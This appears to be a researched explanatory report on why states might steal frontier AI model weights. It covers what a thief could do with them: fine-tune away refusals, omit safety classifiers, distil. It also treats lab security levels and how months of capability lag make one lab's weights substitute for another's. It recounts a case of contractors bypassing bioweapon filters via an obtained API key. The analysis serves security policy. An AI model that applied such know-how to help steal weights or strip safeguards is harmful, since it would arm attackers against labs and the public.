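# When One AI Lab's Model Weights Can Replace Another's for a State Attacker

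## What does a state gain by stealing an AI model's weights?

AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of these numbers until the model becomes good at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies spend billions of dollars developing such models, as the Israeli news site ynet noted in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), and a thief would avoid most of that cost.

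OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop models at or near the best capability of the day, and hold the weights. These companies are called frontier labs, and their best models can do many of the same things. A state attacker (a government service, or a contractor or company working for one) may therefore have a choice of victims. If Anthropic's weights would serve the attacker about as well as OpenAI's, better security at OpenAI may only move the theft to Anthropic; otherwise, it may prevent the theft. How well one lab's weights can replace another's depends first on what a set of weights gives its holder.

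A state has no need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes them for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. Frontier labs mostly keep their best weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that publishing weights makes it harder to monitor how people use and misuse a model than offering it only through an API or a website. A state that steals weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, except that the stolen model is presumably better than any free one. The state gains that improvement over free models, plus whatever it could not have had as a paying customer.

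### What a thief can do with the file

The most direct use of stolen weights is to run the model in private. A lab can log or refuse a customer's requests or close the account, but it can't do this to a thief running the model in its own data centre. According to ynet, a thief could operate the model without any supervision by its developer and without some of the developer's safety mechanisms.

Theft alone removes only some of a lab's safeguards. Some are separate programs, called classifiers, which run alongside the model, screen requests and answers, and block the dangerous ones. A thief can leave these out. Others are behaviors that the lab trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. These are part of the weights, so the thief gets them too.

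Two of Anthropic's 2026 products show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. The system card released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model. They have identical weights, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. A foreign intelligence service could perhaps get a Fable 5 account through a front company, but the account would come with those safeguards, whereas a copy of the weights would not.

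A thief can retrain the model, which makes its trained-in habits a weaker obstacle. Developers routinely fine-tune finished models, which means training them a little further on a small set of chosen examples. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Researchers have repeatedly used fine-tuning to remove refusals from open-weight models, and nothing about a stolen model would prevent this. A state could also fine-tune the model for its own purposes, for example on its military's documents or on software that its analysts use. Some labs sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to show the lab its examples, which an intelligence service would rather not do.

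A third use of stolen weights is to train other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. This doesn't require stolen weights. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026) records Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms distilled Claude through large networks of accounts. But a firm that works through accounts has to pay for or otherwise obtain each answer, and it loses the accounts if the lab notices. A state that holds the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow. It can also record things that labs often withhold from customers, such as the model's full written reasoning and the probability it gave to each possible next word. These make richer training material than the final answers alone.

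Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs could pass the capabilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copies of its products, but the reasoning seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a thief who has the original. A state could also use distillation to build a smaller model that suits the chips it owns.

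Theft may also be the only way to get a lab's best model. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report disclosing a model called "Model 2", which it had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which he estimated was about a month of progress. The gap was larger on CoBench, which asks a model to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had met and solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, stealing it instead of Mythos 5 might greatly help a state trying to speed up its own AI research, but would add little for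 a state that wanted a general assistant.

### What the file leaves out

A state that steals weights still needs chips to run them. NTIA pointed out that large models, and models in heavy use, are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A state that can run a few copies for a team of analysts may be unable to run the thousands it would need to give every ministry an assistant.

The file also lacks the training data and most of the software that surrounds a working product. A model can sometimes recite passages it saw in training, but nobody can reconstruct the whole collection from the weights. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude work on programming projects, an incident the OECD also recorded. The leak contained no weights, and a thief who stole only the weights would have to write its own version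 of the tool or adapt a free one.

Most of a lab's research knowledge stays behind too. A thief can learn a good deal from the weights about how the model is built, but much less about how the lab developed it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes that kind of knowledge as spread across source code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and what staff remember, with no single file to steal. The staff also stay at the lab, working on the next model. The state gets a copy of the model as it was on the day of the theft, which its own engineers must maintain and which the lab will eventually surpass.

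### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How hard a model's weights are to steal depends on who is trying. The usual way of describing this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for RAND, an American research institute with long ties to US national security work. The study sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", meaning roughly the people, time, money and existing access they can put into one operation. It then defines five security levels for labs, each by the class of attacker it should stop. Level 3, for instance, can probably stop attackers of class 3 and below.

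| Class and matching level | Who is attacking | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber powers, in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
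| 5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Two rows of the table cover states, and the same state can fall in either. A leading intelligence service runs many class 4 operations a year but only a handful in class 5. The threat a lab faces therefore depends on both how skilled a government's hackers are and how badly the government wants the lab's weights. A lab at level 4 could expect to withstand routine attempts by such a service but might still lose its weights if stealing them became a national priority.

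Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, defines it as protection that "could plausibly" defeat top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Those institutions may have expertise years ahead of anything public, so defenders have no good way to test against them.

### Where the labs stood in December 2026

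On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, a story that *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) covers in detail. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Level 3 security can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how well both labs protect themselves, put them "not even fully" at level 3.

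Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, though an outside assessor can miss weaknesses just as easily as undisclosed defences. Reuters said it could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

The objection has less bearing on whether a capable state could get in. Anthropic's own August risk report also suggests that one could, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. As Faisal recounts, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or more so. It put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together software flaws nobody else has discovered. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets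 the necessary standard, and that it is investing heavily to get there.

Mowshowitz, reading the same report, noted that Anthropic's weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3", the third tier of the company's own safety scale, which is separate from RAND's. The report also lists work that Anthropic plans to finish before AI can automate most of its research, including "moonshot" security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz doubts that the plans as a whole will be enough.

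Anthropic's remark about other developers deserves more caution, since the company presumably hasn't inspected their systems. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting labs' internal models, also puts frontier companies in general at roughly level 3. If that is right, no lab is out of a capable state's reach, so the state can choose its target largely by what each lab has. Level 3 is a broad band, though, and one lab in it could still be much harder for a particular intelligence service to rob than another.

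The labs could improve on this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists the measures that Rosen thinks necessary: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing employees' access. These measures would slow the development of new models, which a company in a close race will be reluctant to accept on its own. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

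### Has a state already done it?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier lab's weights. Coverage of the Financial Times story treats such a theft as a possibility and cites no past case. The known incidents are of other kinds. In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers, were leaked on a public forum, with no sign of a government behind it. The same year, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took staff discussions about the company's technology, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* also cites.

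A case from 2026 shows how stealing weights differs from misusing access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. They used several models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights; if they had, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model.

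That delay is one reason to put limited trust in the absence of publicly reported thefts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may never notice the theft. A government that stole weights would want to keep it secret, and a lab that found out might too.

Some analysts believe a state has already stolen model weights. Gladstone AI, a US consultancy with unusual access to people inside the labs, published a report in April 2025 that found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) summarises the report as saying that China's human and signals intelligence "probably already" gives it access to critical intellectual property, including model weights and architectures. This is a judgement about Chinese services' capabilities, and it does not identify any stolen model. The labs' poor ratings are consistent with it,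 but they would be the same if nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

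## How can we tell whether a rival's weights would serve instead?

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights, so there is no public record of what such an attacker does when one lab is too hard to steal from. A simple model can still make the question precise by comparing what two labs' weights would be worth to the same attacker. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

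### What economists mean by a substitute

Two goods are substitutes if a buyer can use one in place of the other. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Preference and Indifference Curves* calls them perfect substitutes when a fixed quantity of one always satisfies the buyer as well as a fixed quantity of the other. Its example is two brands of table salt, because for most people a teaspoon of one is always as good as a teaspoon of the other. The two quantities don't have to be equal. In Macmillan's *The Curvature of Indifference Curves*, a shopper who cares only about the total quantity of tortilla chips will always swap one 12-ounce bag for four 3-ounce bags.

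With imperfect substitutes, the rate at which a buyer will trade one for the other depends on what the buyer already has. A shopper with plenty of bananas may give up several for one more strawberry, but a shopper with only a few won't.

Model weights fit this picture badly in one respect. A thief can copy a stolen file as many times as it likes, so it can't make up for a weaker model by stealing four copies. Whether lab B's weights could replace lab A's therefore depends on how much of the benefit of A's weights the thief would get from a single copy of B's.

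Competition regulators use a closer measure called the diversion ratio. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* describes it as the fraction of the sales lost by one product, say after a price rise, that go to a second product. The equivalent for theft would be the share of attackers who turn to lab B when they can't steal from lab A. Calculating it would require records of attackers switching targets, whereas a measure based on value needs only a judgement about what the attacker wants.

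### The substitution ratio

Take an attacker with a particular goal. Let V(A) be the value of lab A's weights for that goal, V(B) the value of lab B's weights, and V(0) the value of the attacker's best alternative, meaning the most useful model it can have without stealing. The substitution ratio of B for A is

(V(B) − V(0)) / (V(A) − V(0))

A ratio of 1 means that B's weights would give the attacker all the extra value that A's would, and a ratio of 0 means that they would add nothing to what the attacker can already get. If B's weights are worse than the best alternative, the formula gives a negative number, but the ratio is effectively 0 because the attacker would use the alternative instead.

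Subtracting V(0) makes a large difference. Suppose A's weights are worth 100 to the attacker, B's are worth 95 and a free model is worth 90. The attacker can have 90 without stealing anything, so A's weights add 10 and B's add 5, and the ratio is 0.5. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 0.95 and B would look like a nearly perfect replacement.

Researchers who study open-weight models reason similarly about "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines this as the risk that such models add relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a release as adding little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also says that most evaluations still don't compare models with these baselines systematically.

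Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin" if open-weight models are just a couple of months behind the frontier. He makes an exception for unreleased models, especially if they could speed up the attacker's own AI research.

The best alternative to stealing lab A's weights depends on the attacker and its goal. A government with a strong AI industry may be able to use a domestic model that nobody else can download. Paid access to A's model is another alternative, but its usefulness depends on the goal. A ministry that wants to summarise public documents gets nearly as much from an account with A as it would from the weights, so it has little reason to steal them. The same account is far less useful for weapons research, which the lab would try to block and might report.

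### A worked example

Suppose that lab A has the leading model and lab B is 2 months behind, meaning that B's model is as capable now as A's was 2 months ago. Suppose also that the attacker's best alternative is the best free model, which is 4 months behind. The ratio then depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

| Attacker's goal | V(0) | V(B) | V(A) | Ratio of B for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
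| The largest possible lead over the free model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A skill the frontier reached 5 months ago | 1 | 1 | 1 | None, as there is nothing to gain |
| A skill the frontier reached 3 months ago | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A skill the frontier reached 1 month ago | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Something that concerns company A itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, each month of lead over the free model is worth one unit. B's weights give the attacker 2 months and A's give it 4, so the ratio is 2/4.

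The next three rows are about a single skill, which a model either has or lacks. If A's model acquired the skill 3 months ago, B's model has it too, because B is only 2 months behind, but the free model doesn't have it yet. Either lab's weights would serve the attacker equally well. If A's model acquired the skill only 1 month ago, B's model doesn't have it, so stealing B's weights wouldn't give the attacker the skill. If A's model acquired it 5 months ago, the free model already has it, so the attacker has no reason to steal either lab's weights.

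The last row covers goals such as studying the behavior of A's model because a foreign army relies on it. B's model would be no use for this, even if it were better than A's in every respect.

### Goals that need a threshold and goals that need a lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws a similar distinction. They modelled how capabilities spread among developers as training gets cheaper, so applying their argument to thieves extends it. Some uses have a performance threshold. Language models trained with little computing power struggled to write coherent sentences, and they could power a chatbot only above a certain performance. Some uses also have a ceiling, beyond which a better model hardly helps. One of their examples is a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases. A thief whose intended use has such a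 ceiling should be indifferent between A and B once both are good enough.

In other uses the value comes from beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be worth a lot. Whether an attacker in a contest needs the leading model depends on what the opponent has. If the opponent uses a model 3 months behind A's, B's weights are enough to win and the ratio is 1. If the opponent's model is only 1 month behind, the attacker needs A's weights to win. And if the opponent is using A's own model, stealing it gets the attacker a draw at best, to the extent that the model decides the outcome.

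Real goals don't fit either type neatly. Most thresholds are gradual, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, so a model slightly below one may still be somewhat useful. A goal that needs a lead can also consist of many thresholds. For example, a state might want AI for hundreds of different tasks, with a roughly constant number becoming possible each month. B's weights would let it do half of the new tasks that A's would, which again gives 0.5.

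The distinction also affects how long stolen weights stay valuable. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, a RAND researcher, whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation overtakes it. Nevo thought this was relevant to competition between countries over who has the most capable models, though even there a theft might give an attacker years of advantage. He was more worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible". The company having a better model a few months later makes no difference for that purpose.

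A state may well have goals of both types. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China appears to be competing for reach, with free models that are good enough for many applications. That would suggest China is fairly unconcerned about whose model is best. But Lohn also called China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed", and said the leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, particularly in cybersecurity.

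### The ratio depends on direction and on the goal

The relation between two labs is lopsided. With the attacker that wants the largest lead, the ratio of B for A is 0.5, but the ratio of A for B is 4/2, or 2. An attacker that wanted A's weights and has to settle for B's loses half of its expected gain. One that was going after B's weights and gets A's instead doubles it. Calling the two models substitutes hides this difference, which matters for working out what happens when one of the labs improves its security. (An attacker that prefers B in the first place probably thinks it has a better chance of success there, and the ratio doesn't take that into account.)

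For the skill that is 3 months old, the ratio is 1 in both directions. For the skill that is 1 month old, B's weights were never worth stealing, so the formula divides by zero and the ratio of A for B has no finite value.

The ratio between two models also depends on the attacker's goal. Macmillan's chapter offers a parallel in a consumer who treats bananas and strawberries as almost the same thing when she is short of food, because she only wants the calories, but wants some of each when she has plenty. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* likewise calls for assessing one threat at a time. In 2024 it judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but it found clear harm from their use to make fake sexual images of real people.

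If an attacker has several goals, add up the value of each lab's weights across those goals, then divide B's total by A's. Suppose an intelligence service values the 3-month-old skill at 9 and the 1-month-old skill at 1. B's weights are then worth 9 and A's 10, so the ratio is 0.9. If the two values were swapped, the ratio would be 0.1, even though neither model had changed. A leaderboard that shows B slightly behind A is consistent with either ratio.

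### What happens when free models catch up

If value grows by the same amount with each month of lead, the formula reduces to

1 − (B's gap behind A) / (the free model's gap behind A)

In the example, the ratio is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. If the free model improves to 3 months behind A, the ratio falls to about 0.33. If it improves to 2 months behind, it is level with B and the ratio is 0. Stealing B's weights is then pointless, although B is still 2 months behind A. A's weights are still worth stealing because they are 2 months ahead of the free model.

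The ratio changes more abruptly when the goal has a threshold. For the 3-month-old skill, the ratio stays at 1 until the free model acquires the skill. After that, neither lab's weights are worth stealing for that skill.

The 4-month gap in the example is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found recent open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a rival lab had stayed 2 months behind the leader throughout, its ratio for an attacker seeking a lead in cyber skills would have fallen from 0.67–0.8 to 0.5–0.71. Progress by open-weight developers can therefore make one frontier lab's weights a worse substitute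 for another's.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that the Chinese company's Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on November 4. Judging by that index alone, an attacker would have nothing to gain from stealing GPT-6 Astra once those weights were public, but Astra could still be better at a particular skill that the average doesn't show.

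The best closed models were still worth having. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55 points, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the top closed models were about 11 to 12 points ahead in early December.

### Where the model is weak

The formula assumes the values are known, but an attacker has to choose a target before it has the weights. In Oregon State University's chapter, the theory of choice requires people to know something about the goods, and the example of someone who doesn't is an American who can't read Hindi facing a menu written entirely in Hindi. An attacker can learn about a released model by opening an account and testing it, but this doesn't work for a model that the lab keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners. Lohn said of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 that if China wants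 to know what the model can do, "they have to steal it". If the goal is to find out what Anthropic has, no other lab's weights would serve.

An attacker in this position must work with probabilities. Suppose it needs a skill that free models lack, and thinks there is a 90% chance that A's model has it and a 45% chance that B's does. The expected values are 0.9 and 0.45, so the ratio is 0.5. Someone who knew both models well might calculate 0 or 1 instead, which would misrepresent how the attacker sees its options. A lab that announces a new skill becomes more attractive to this attacker, even if its rival has quietly developed the same one.

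On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading cyber power can last up to a year, much longer than the 2 months between A and B, so the attacker also has to guess which lab will be ahead when it gets the weights. If it thinks A and B are equally likely to be in the lead by then, with the other 2 months behind, each lab's weights have an expected value of 3 and the ratio is 1. The weights of two labs that keep overtaking each other may therefore be close substitutes for an attacker planning a long operation, even if they aren't for one that could act tomorrow.

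The formula also assumes the attacker wants only one model. This is reasonable if A's model can do everything B's can, because an attacker with A's weights would gain nothing from B's. But suppose B's model has a skill, worth 1, that A's lacks. B's weights are now worth 3, A's are worth 4 and the two together are worth 5. The ratio of B for A is 0.75, which makes B a good replacement, but an attacker that already has A's weights can still gain 1 by stealing B's. The two could be worth even more together if the attacker used each model to check the other's work.

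An earlier theft also changes the attacker's best alternative. In the original example, which leaves out the additional skill, an attacker that already holds B's weights has a model worth 2. A's weights would then add 2 instead of 4, just as if the free model had caught up with B.

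## How many months separate the leading models?

The worked example assumed that lab B was 2 months behind lab A. Estimating this gap for real labs requires placing their models on one capability scale and then converting differences on that scale into time. There are several ways to do each step, and they can give answers that differ by months for the same pair of models.

### One scale from many tests

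A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. A benchmark is useful only for a while. When it is new, most models may score near 0%, and once the best models score near 100%, it can no longer distinguish between them. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, so two models may have no benchmark in common.

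The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by fitting one statistical model to all the scores together. It covers Epoch AI's collection of 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models. The fit gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The score it expects is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope (a) is 0.1, a model 10 points above D should score 73%, and one 30 points above should score 95%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the actual scores. Researchers can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests.

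Epoch adjusts the scores beforehand so that random guessing counts as zero, takes each model's best result on each benchmark, and leaves out models with fewer than four results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It intends the scale to be linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should be as big an improvement as one from 100 to 110.

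Scores change slightly whenever Epoch adds data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. A gap is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

The scores also have a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in one version, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. In November 2026 Epoch changed its statistical method so it could state the odds that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%.

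### From points to months

The simplest way to convert a gap in points to months is to divide it by the monthly rate of progress. Epoch estimated that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, after that. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. Dividing 8 by 1.25 gives 6.4 months, but Epoch's published figure for the same gap is 4 months.

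One possible explanation is that progress had sped up. For 8 points to equal 4 months, the frontier would have to be moving at 24 points a year. Epoch's list of record scores shows nothing like that: the record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, which is still about 15 points a year. (Epoch's own estimate for the period since September 2024 is 14, which would make the gap 6.9 months.)

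Most of the difference comes from Epoch's method, which doesn't divide by a pace. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This standard is generous because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

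Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, shows the effect. It scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on November 18, 2025. By the strict standard, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 5 months behind at release and 6.3 months behind by May 28. It trailed the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, by 7.8 points on May 28, which is 6.2 months at 1.25 points per month. The two methods agree almost exactly without the 5% allowance.

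Epoch's figure of four months is roughly the smallest lag consistent with the data. The best estimate is about six months, which would matter more to an attacker comparing two sets of weights.

Converting a score gap into months by division also has a weakness, because progress comes in uneven jumps. Epoch said the 8-point gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than 8 months apart.

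### How far behind each lab has been

A forum analysis from early 2026 applied the division method to each lab. It drew a straight line through the record scores since April 2024, rising at 15 points a year, and found the date when the line reached the score of each lab's best model. The time since that date was the lab's lag. The table gives the smallest and largest lag the analysis found for each lab. The last column gives each lab's lag at a later date, calculated from Epoch's scores by dividing the lab's distance behind the leading model by 1.25 points a month.

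| Lab | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Behind the leader on July 31, 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sep 2024) | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 6.3 |
| xAI | 1.0 (Jul 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) | 6.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) | 6.5 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (Jul 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) | 7.1 |
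| Mistral | 4.6 (Jul 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) | 16.0 |
| Meta | 5.0 (Jul 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) | 6.5 |

Anthropic's smallest and largest lags fall in the same month, and so do Google DeepMind's. This happens because a lab's lag grows by one month every month between releases, even if its research is going well, and then drops on the day it releases a new model. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before a release in February 2025 and 1.2 months behind just after it.

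Meta is a more extreme case. It was 19.5 months behind the line in February 2026, but in April it released Muse Spark, which was 6 points, or about 5 months, behind the leader.

The analysis reports extremes, but a lab spends most of its time between them. The trend line is an average, so a lab that releases an unusually strong model gets a negative lag, which means only that it was ahead of the trend. Individual scores have errors of about 3 points either way, so a lag of a month or two could be noise. Some readers objected that the index may undervalue Claude's strengths.

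Even so, the snapshot shows a large difference between labs. At the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to separate, and Google, Meta and xAI were more than 6 months behind them. Moonshot, which is missing from the forum analysis, was third, with its Kimi K3 about 4 months behind the leaders. Moonshot published K3's weights soon afterwards. An attacker that wanted general capability would then have had little reason to steal any model that Google, Meta or xAI was selling at the time, because it could download a better one.

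### The leading labs in autumn 2026

Google caught up a good deal in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the top score, 169 points, to both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public on October 13, scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. Google's gap with the leaders shrank from 12 points to 3, or from 9.6 months to 2.4 at 15 points a year.

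On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174. That put GPT-6 Astra 5 points behind, or 4 months at a rate of 1.25 points a month, and Gemini 4 Argon 8 points behind, or 6.4 months. But GPT-6 Astra had been tied for first until the day before, so measured by how long ago the frontier was at Astra's level, its lag was one day.

Both answers are correct, and they are useful for different things. Four months is an estimate of how long OpenAI would need to match Fable 5.2 if it improved at the usual pace. One day is how long the public had been able to use a better model than Astra. When a lab makes an unusually large jump, the first number is large immediately, while the second starts at zero and grows.

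OpenAI responded in less than 4 months, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists these two models as the top two on Epoch's index.

Artificial Analysis broadly agrees about which models are at the top. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62 points. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Opus 5.5 had 59. Google seems to be a close third, at least by this measure, though three weeks earlier its best model on the index was Gemini 4 Argon, with 50.

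The two organisations have sometimes disagreed about which model was in the lead. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee scored it 2 points above Fable 5.1, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored it 5 points below. They use different scales, so the sizes of those gaps aren't comparable. The rankings differ partly because rival models have different strengths, so the choice of tests can decide which model comes first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a third benchmark, GDPx, which consists of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

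### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch's scores show how often a different lab took the lead. The table starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Date | New leader | Points ahead of the previous leader | Time the lab stayed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 6.6 | 200 days |
| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.0 | 16 days |
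| April 16, 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2.4 | 216 days |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.8 | 23 days |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.0 | 180 days |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.8 | About 3 months |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | About 2 months |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 5 | – |

Between September 2024 and November 2026, the leading lab stayed ahead for an average of 3.7 months at a time. Until June 2026, OpenAI led except for two periods of a few weeks when Google was ahead. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have alternated in the lead.

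In six of the eight rows, the new leader was ahead by less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Some of these changes of leader may not have been real, and either Opus 5.5 or Astra could have been narrowly ahead in October, when they tied for the lead.

An attacker that needs a year to carry out a theft would have picked OpenAI, the leader, if it had chosen its target on November 9, 2025. Over the next 12 months the lead passed to Google, back to OpenAI, to Anthropic, to OpenAI again and finally to Anthropic. OpenAI was no longer leading at the end of that period, but it was never far behind, so the choice would have been poor but not disastrous.

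### How far behind are the free models?

Epoch's 4-month estimate covers the period up to May 2026. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was 3 months and about 7 points. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also largely reflect the gap between Chinese and American labs.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study, found a larger gap using 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. When an open-weight model first crossed a threshold, the study recorded how many months earlier a closed model had done so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

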